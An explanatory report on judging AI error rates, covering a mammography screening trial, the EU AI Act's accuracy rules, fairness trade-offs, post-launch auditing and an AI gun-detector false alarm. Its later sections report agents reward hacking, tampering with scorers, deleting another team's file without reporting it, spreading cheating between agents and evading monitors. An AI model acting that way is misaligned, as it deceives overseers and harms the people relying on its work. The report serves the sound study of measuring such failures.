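The rise in sensitivity looks like the stronger result because chance is an unlikely explanation for it (p = 0.031), but most of the rise comes from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The value of the improvement therefore depends mostly on what the extra cancers would have done if nobody had found them.

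Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some may have been dangerous tumours that would have surfaced after the two years of follow-up. Others might never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis. Until researchers know more, the safest reading is that AI-supported screening found more cancers with far less work and about the same number of false positives, and that interval cancers did not rise by more than the margin.

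The result applies to this way of working, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It comes from one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

The choice of margin deserves as much attention as the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's mammography system with the first radiologist to read each scan, on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. The follow-up lasted 39 months, so these figures are not comparable with the Swedish ones. The AI's specificity was lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, but the difference was within the study's margin of 5%.

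When positives are rare, the same margin for sensitivity and specificity permits very different numbers of errors. A 5% margin may be sensible for sensitivity, but for specificity it would have allowed the AI to produce about twice as many false positives as the first reader, or nearly 5,000 extra per 100,000 women. The actual difference was about 900 per 100,000.

### The EU's "appropriate level of accuracy"

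Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. The high-risk category covers uses such as education, law enforcement and public services, as well as AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

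Accuracy has a broad meaning here. The European Commission, quoted by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, explains it as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and says it should not be confused with statistical accuracy. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can therefore use sensitivity, weighted cost or any other suitable measure. The system's technical documentation must list and justify the measures and give the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people the system is meant for. The instructions for use must also declare the accuracy levels and measures, so that a hospital buying the system can see them.

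The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate, for several reasons. EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave technical details to standards, so that the law doesn't go out of date. The same article has to cover both exam marking and tumour detection, and no single error rate would suit both. Experts in most fields also don't agree on an acceptable error rate.

This leaves many decisions to the provider, which in most cases also assesses its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system looks accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the acceptance level. In the screening example, the maker of system A could choose plain accuracy, test on a random sample and set the level at 95%. A would then pass with 97.8% and B would fail with 90.1%. The maker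 of system B could choose balanced accuracy, test on equal numbers of positives and negatives and set the level at 90%. B would then pass with 92.5% and A would fail with 89.0%.

Both makers could document every step. The paper therefore asks providers to report separate measures alongside any combined score, and to explain both the statistics and the value judgements behind their choices. This would help an inspector see why each maker's system passed its own test, though the inspector would still have to decide whether either level of error was appropriate.

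Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system follows a standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system complies with the law and bear the burden of proving otherwise. Accuracy is one of ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards.

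Work on the accuracy standard has barely begun. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the standard to be prEN 18229-2, a draft then titled "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed that draft under the title "Transparency". Accuracy has moved to a new document, prEN 18229-4, which has a start date of 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body. DIN's page for prEN 18229-2 still shows the old title above a summary of a transparency standard, so anyone looking for the accuracy rules can easily open the wrong document.

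The new standard is unlikely to contain error limits. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance "not specific to any particular sector". A standard for every sector can tell providers how to choose and justify a measure, but it can hardly set a maximum miss rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the narrower standards on computer vision and language are also unlikely to contain limits.

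The other standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A year after the announcement, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management.

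The delay is one reason the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to skin cancer systems such as DERM.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Even a standard that only describes procedures can affect how much error the public must accept, for example by requiring only the measured value, rather than its confidence bound, to meet the limit.

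### A rule with a number

Rules for a single narrow task can set a numerical limit on errors. The digital identity guidelines for federal agencies from NIST, the US standards agency, allow a face or fingerprint login check to wrongly match two different people in at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons.

A numerical limit works here because the task is the same wherever people log in, and testers can measure the error rate easily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match, by the rule of three. Photographs of 250 people provide 31,125 pairs, although pairs that share a person aren't fully independent. The harm from one error is also limited, because the guidelines allow biometrics only together with something the user has, such as a security key.

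The same number would be a poor limit for watchlist searches. If the police compared one face with a watchlist of 10,000 people, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would give an innocent person about a 63% chance of matching someone on it. The AI Act would need a separate limit for each use, and many of the uses it classes as high-risk have no cheap test and no second check to catch errors.

### Whether every group must pass

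A system can meet an acceptance level on average and still fail some of the people it serves. For example, if nine-tenths of cancer cases are in a majority group, a system that finds 92% of those cases and 72% of the cases in the minority group has an overall sensitivity of 90%. The AI Act requires providers to report accuracy for specific groups, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat it as an open question whether every relevant group must meet the threshold.

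The Swedish trial shows why the type of acceptance level matters. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are harder to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. A floor of 75% for every group would have ruled out AI-supported reading because of these women, although their measured sensitivity rose by more than the average. A rule that each group must do no worse than under current practice would give a more sensible result in this case.

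Such a rule works only for groups recorded in the data. The Swedish researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the benefit was the same across ethnic groups. The NHS study of Google's system checked for demographic differences and found no systematic ones.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a system is good enough for all 20 groups tested but has a 5% chance of failing each group's test by bad luck. If the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Testers can reduce this risk by naming the most important groups in advance and recruiting enough positive cases from each.

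### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Some people want equal error rates across groups, not only a minimum standard for each. When prevalence differs between groups, the rates cannot all be equal unless the system makes no false positives or finds no positives.

Take an invented tool that forecasts reoffending in two groups of 3,000 people. In both, its precision is 60% and its miss rate is 30%:

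| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 30% |
| Positives | 1,500 | 900 |
| True positives | 1,050 | 630 |
| Misses | 450 | 270 |
| False positives | 700 | 420 |
| Negatives | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20.0% |

A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be a false positive in group 1. The miss rate fixes the number of true positives, and the precision then fixes how many false positives go with them. Group 1 has more of both, but fewer negatives to divide the false positives by. In general,

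false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Equalising the false positive rates makes the groups differ in precision or miss rate instead. If group 2 stays as it is and group 1's false positive rate falls to 20%, group 1's precision must be 77.8% if its miss rate equals group 2's, or its miss rate must be 70% if its precision equals group 2's.

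This conflict became famous through COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that black and white defendants rated higher risk reoffended at similar rates. Both statements were correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula above and showed that no imperfect tool could equalise both rates between the two groups, because recorded reoffending was more common among the black defendants.

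### Which equality matters

The argument on ProPublica's side is that, among people who would not reoffend, the chance of being flagged as dangerous should not depend on race. This argument is powerful when a flag leads to jail or the loss of a benefit.

But two groups' false positive rates can become equal without anyone being better off. Suppose the police arrest 2,000 more people in group 1 who clearly pose little risk, and the tool flags none of them. Group 1 now has 3,500 negatives, and its 700 false positives give a rate of 20%, the same as in group 2. The same 700 people are still needlessly flagged, and 2,000 others have been needlessly arrested.

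Those who favour equal precision argue that a flag should indicate the same chance of reoffending in every group. If 78% of flagged people in one group reoffended and 60% in the other, a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on the second group. People with a closely related view want calibrated scores in every group and one decision threshold for all. That threshold gives the lowest weighted cost for a given k, and two people with the same risk get the same decision. Equal false positive rates would usually require a separate threshold for each group, so some people would avoid a flag because of their race while others with the same risk would be flagged.

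Calibration is a weak safeguard by itself, since a model that gave everyone in a group the group's average risk would be calibrated. The labels may also be biased. COMPAS forecasts are checked against new arrests or charges, so if the police watch one group more closely, that group's recorded rate of reoffending will be too high even if both groups behave alike.

When the people a system flags receive help, the miss rate is usually the error rate to compare across groups. Hardly anyone would object to system A if it had 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity in every group. If 2% of one group and 0.5% of another had cancer, its precision would be 45% in the first group and 17% in the second. But people with cancer would be equally likely to be found in both groups, and people without it would be equally likely to have a needless examination. Precision would be lower in the second group only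 because a smaller share of its members have cancer.

Others doubt that equality is the right aim. In the reoffending example, one way to equalise the false positive rates was to let group 1's miss rate rise from 30% to 70%. This would miss 600 more reoffenders, whose victims may well belong to the same group, and would help no one in group 2. In medicine, it would be perverse to make a system worse for one group of patients merely to match another. Setting a minimum standard for each group and trying to improve the worst result avoids this. This approach allows gaps that some people will find unfair, so the service should publish the error counts for each group.

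## Checking errors once the system is in use

A test result holds for the cases in the test and for the way people used the system at the time. Both can change after launch, and the usual performance figures may improve while the system becomes less useful.

### When the mix of cases changes

Researchers call a change in the cases over time drift, and a change in prevalence is its simplest form. Suppose the cancer in the screening example becomes ten times rarer, while system A still finds 80% of cancers and flags 2% of the people without one:

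| | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 80 |
| Misses | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| Accuracy | 97.82% | 97.98% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Weighted cost of A at k = 20 | 5,980 | 2,398 |
| Weighted cost of flagging nobody | 20,000 | 2,000 |

A's accuracy has gone up and its weighted cost has more than halved, yet the service would now do better to switch it off. If A produces scores, a higher threshold may make it worth using again. The odds of cancer have fallen about tenfold, so a score that used to mean a 4.8% chance of cancer now means about 0.5%. The threshold on the old scores should therefore rise to about 34%.

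The warning sign is precision, which the service learns from its follow-up examinations. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, favour it for a similar reason: when attacks on a network become rarer, analysts waste a larger share of their time on false alarms even if the false positive rate stays constant. But several different faults can cause the same fall in precision:

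| What changed | People flagged | Cancers found | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,780 | 800 | 28.8% | 200 |
| Prevalence fell to 0.1% | 2,078 | 80 | 3.8% | 20 |
| False positive rate rose to 20% | 20,600 | 800 | 3.9% | 200 |
| Sensitivity fell to 8% | 2,060 | 80 | 3.9% | 920 |

The higher false positive rate shows up as a jump in the number of people flagged. If follow-up tests find fewer cancers, the cancer may have become rarer, or system A may have stopped detecting it, perhaps because hospitals bought a new scanner. To find out whether system A missed 20 cases or 920, the service has to examine some of the people it cleared.

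### Finding the misses

At 1% prevalence, a random audit of 1,000 of the people A clears finds only about two of its 200 misses on average, and about one audit in eight finds none. If an audit finds two, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses runs from about 24 to about 700, so A's sensitivity could be anything from 53% to 97%. An audit of this size would probably detect a drop in sensitivity to 8%, because it would then find about nine cancers, but it would not detect most smaller changes.

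The service can find more missed cancers with the same 1,000 examinations by using the scores to choose whom to examine. If A and B are one model with two thresholds, 150 of A's misses are among the 8,070 people who score just below A's threshold, and the other 50 are among the 89,150 people with lower scores. Examining only people from the first group would find about 19 cancers, but it would leave out cancers in people with very low scores, which may reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

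A better split is 340 people from just below the threshold and 660 from the rest, which finds about seven cancers. Each cancer from the first group represents about 24 misses (8,070 / 340), and each from the second about 135 (89,150 / 660). The sum estimates total misses as precisely as a random audit of nearly 1,900 people would.

The service can also slip scans from patients with confirmed cancer into the normal workload. With 300 such scans, it can measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about five percentage points, however rare the cancer has become. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes the same method at American airports, where undercover investigators try to carry simulated weapons past the screeners. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It builds opportunities to cheat into computing tasks so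 that a program can reliably record whether an agent took one.

Planted cases can only contain the kinds of positive that people already know about. If doctors and the system overlook the same sort of tumour, nobody will plant it. Cancer registries can reveal some of these missed tumours, because they show which of the people A cleared later fell ill. Registries cover nearly everyone and cost little, but the results may take years, so a service also needs planted scans for early warning.

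Monitoring of AI agents can also miss errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in records of agents' work and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, and NIST says its own cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. If a monitor catches 80% of the known examples, reports cheating in 4% of runs and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 5%, or higher if undiscovered cheats are harder to detect than known ones.

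### What people do with an alert

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a teenager who had been eating a bag of crisps. The detector, made by Omnilert, searches pictures from the school district's security cameras. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had checked and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23.

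Tsui and Sottile reported that week, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that armed police handcuffed and searched the boy. He and three friends filed a lawsuit in November 2026. According to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the lawsuit describes eight officers, several with guns drawn, who forced all four boys to their knees and handcuffed them.

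The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports more specific findings from the state's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on required a call to the police, so fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags required a call. But some of the other alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong 99% of the time. The 99% figure is also not the false positive rate, which would have to count all the harmless scenes that more than 7,000 cameras recorded without an alert.

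None of this reveals the miss rate, because a gun that the software misses leaves no record unless someone sees it or fires it. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert. The suit alleges, though no court has yet established, that the company's system was running and failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

According to the Baltimore lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If such scores were calibrated, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a firearm. Since fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts needed the police, either scores that high are very rare or a 90% score greatly overstates the chance of a firearm. The district could find out which is true by sorting its past alerts by score.

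A false positive at these schools usually takes a couple of minutes of staff time, and the reviewers at Kenwood corrected the error that quickly. The harm came from what happened afterwards, and an estimate of k has to include it. As an invented example, suppose a cancelled alert normally costs one unit, but one in every 1,000 leads to an armed stop that costs another 1,000 units. The average false positive then costs two units, and k is half of what it would be if only the reviewers' time were counted.

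Making the false positives less harmful may be easier than making them rarer. The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them police, and that enlarging the picture on a phone could hide the message cancelling the alert. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having all recipients view them in the same app.

The four boys are Black, and the family of the boy with the crisps suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, which detects objects and doesn't take race into account. But only a comparison of false positive rates would show whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The finding also doesn't show whether staff and police respond to the same alert in the same way regardless of who is in the picture.

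The principal at Kenwood acted on an alert that others had already dismissed. Marwah and colleagues describe the opposite danger, alarm fatigue, in which operators see so many false alarms that they ignore every alarm. In the screening example, 91% of the people B flags don't have the cancer. If doctors get used to this and dismiss 20% of the real cancers among B's flags, they will find 760 cancers, fewer than the 800 they would find by acting on every flag from A, even though B had the higher sensitivity in the test.

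Alarm fatigue is visible in staff records before it is visible in patient outcomes. Staff respond more slowly and dismiss more alerts, even though the system's precision hasn't changed. The service can measure alarm fatigue directly with planted positives if it records what the doctors did as well as what the system flagged.

### Errors over many steps

A screening system makes one decision per person, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each step has an error rate e and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

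1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.5% per step, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. For a 90% chance of finishing all 200 without an error, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 1,900 per step.

Steps are rarely independent, because an agent that misreads a file early on may build everything else on the mistake. Dependence doesn't change the average number of errors, which is still 200 × 0.005 = 1 per task. It changes how they are spread:

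| How the errors fall | Average errors per task | Tasks with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every task | 1 | 100% |
| Independently | 1 | 63% |
| In runs of five | 1 | About 18% |
| At every step of one task in 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

When errors cluster, more tasks are free of errors, but the tasks that go wrong have more errors each. Developers can check for clustering by counting errors per task. If errors were independent and averaged one per task, about 37% of tasks would have none, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. Higher shares of tasks with none and with three or more are evidence of clustering.

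The error rate per task also depends on how many mistakes the agent repairs. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its independent mistakes, the chance that at least one remains after 200 steps falls from 63% to about 10%. An error rate per step can't be converted into an error rate per task without knowing whether mistakes are independent and how often the agent repairs them, so it is safer to test whole tasks of realistic length.

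Errors can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching cheats wasn't enough to stop the spread, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A company that tests its agents one at a time could seriously underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

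### What a cheating rate leaves out

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

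Because the rate counts whole runs, nobody has to guess how errors at separate steps combine. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of scenario, so a buyer with similar tasks has good reason to prefer the first model. Small differences are less reliable. An average of 0.8% could also come from a model that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, and a buyer whose work resembled that scenario would see a cheating rate far above 0.8%.

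Like accuracy, the cheating rate gives little information about severity. Faisal's list of cheating behaviours includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The run would have counted the same if the agent had only edited a test score in a throwaway project. A model that cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs and does 100 units of harm each time is worse than one that cheats in 80 and does 5 units each time, because it does 800 units of harm in total rather than 400.

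Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small cheats are a warning about important work. Treating a high rate of small cheats as a warning is sensible, but a low rate is weaker grounds for reassurance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It also found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, so the rate depends on the environment as well as the model. Harm can also grow while the rate stays constant. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could find more damaging cheats that are harder to detect.

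Reports from users give a rough idea of how severity varies. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people presumably post about dramatic failures more often than dull ones, so multiplying these shares by Gray Swan's rates would be wrong. Still, if a minor incident counts as 1 unit of harm, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the 121 severe incidents would account for 62% of the total. If a severe one counts as 1,000, they would account for 94%.

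### Rare severe harm

When a few errors cause most of the harm, the average error cost depends on events that may never occur in a test. In an invented example, agent C causes 1,000 units of harm every year through small mistakes. Agent D causes only 500, but each year it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million units of harm in a disaster. D's average is 500 + 100 = 600 units a year, so D looks much safer.

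The comparison depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, D's average rises to 1,500 and C is the better choice. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below even 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster, added up over all copies of the agent. Ten years without one would be very weak evidence, since D would have a 99% chance of getting through them without a disaster even if the risk were 1 in 1,000.

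This is the main argument for a separate hard limit on severe harm. The limit makes developers argue directly about the chance of disaster, whereas a weighted score would let them offset it with fewer small mistakes. The limit also suits irreversible harms. An average is a reasonable guide for someone who will face the same gamble many times, but a hospital that kills a hundred patients through one software fault can't make up for it with several good years.

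Engineers already use limits of this kind. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, explain that safety standards allow some risk of critical events, as long as it is tolerable. For a system that detects attacks on a car's internal network, they derive an acceptable level of 0.01. They propose that a classifier should act only on predictions that are safe enough and leave the rest to a fallback. In the screening example, a service that wanted at most 1 cancer per 1,000 people cleared couldn't let A clear all 97,220 people, because about 2 in 1,000 of them have cancer. It could let A clear the 89,150 with the lowest scores, of whom 0.6 in 1,000 have cancer, and send the others to a doctor.

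The reply is that a hard limit still trades ordinary benefit against disasters, without stating how much harm a disaster is assumed to do. Any limit above zero accepts some disasters, and a limit of zero rules out almost every useful system. Suppose that tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000 means giving up 200 units of ordinary benefit a year. The change is worthwhile only if a disaster does more than about 2.2 million units of harm (200 / 0.00009), even if nobody has calculated that figure.

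That is correct, and it is a good reason to do the calculation before choosing a limit, but the average is still no better a guide when its probabilities are guesses. A sensible compromise is to exclude every system that can't be shown to meet the limit and choose among the rest by weighted cost. The limit also has to account for the number of systems in use. If 1,000 independent systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is almost 10%.

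### New threshold, new k or withdrawal

A service should write down before the launch which findings will lead to which change, just as it sets the acceptance level in advance.

The service should move the threshold when prevalence or the meaning of the scores has changed but the system still ranks people well. At k = 20, about 4.8% of the people who score just above the threshold should have the cancer. If follow-up examinations show that clearly fewer do, the service should raise the threshold. If an audit shows that clearly more than 4.8% of the people just below the threshold have the cancer, the service should lower it. These checks have to be frequent where adversaries are involved.

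Changing k requires a different kind of evidence, that the harm from an error has changed. Better treatment for late cancers makes a miss less harmful, and a longer wait for examinations makes a false positive more harmful. Both lower k. If k falls from 20 to 10, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. A staff shortage is not a reason to change k, as Philadelphia's probation department showed, and neither is a system's failure to reach its acceptance level.

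The service should withdraw a system that cannot meet its acceptance level at any threshold, does worse than the practice it replaced, or breaks a hard limit. It should also withdraw a system whose misses it can no longer measure, because it then cannot tell whether any of those conditions applies.

Monthly checks, like tests of many groups, will raise some false alarms by chance. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. For ordinary errors, the first bad result should therefore lead to a larger audit, and the system should be withdrawn only if the audit confirms the result. For errors that cause severe harm, it is better to suspend the system before investigating, provided people can safely manage without it.

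The conditions for switching a system back on should address what went wrong. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the Baltimore students want a court to bar the county from using the gun detector until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. They don't ask for a lower false positive rate. Even a much more accurate detector will eventually raise a false alarm, and someone will have to make sure the police know it is false.
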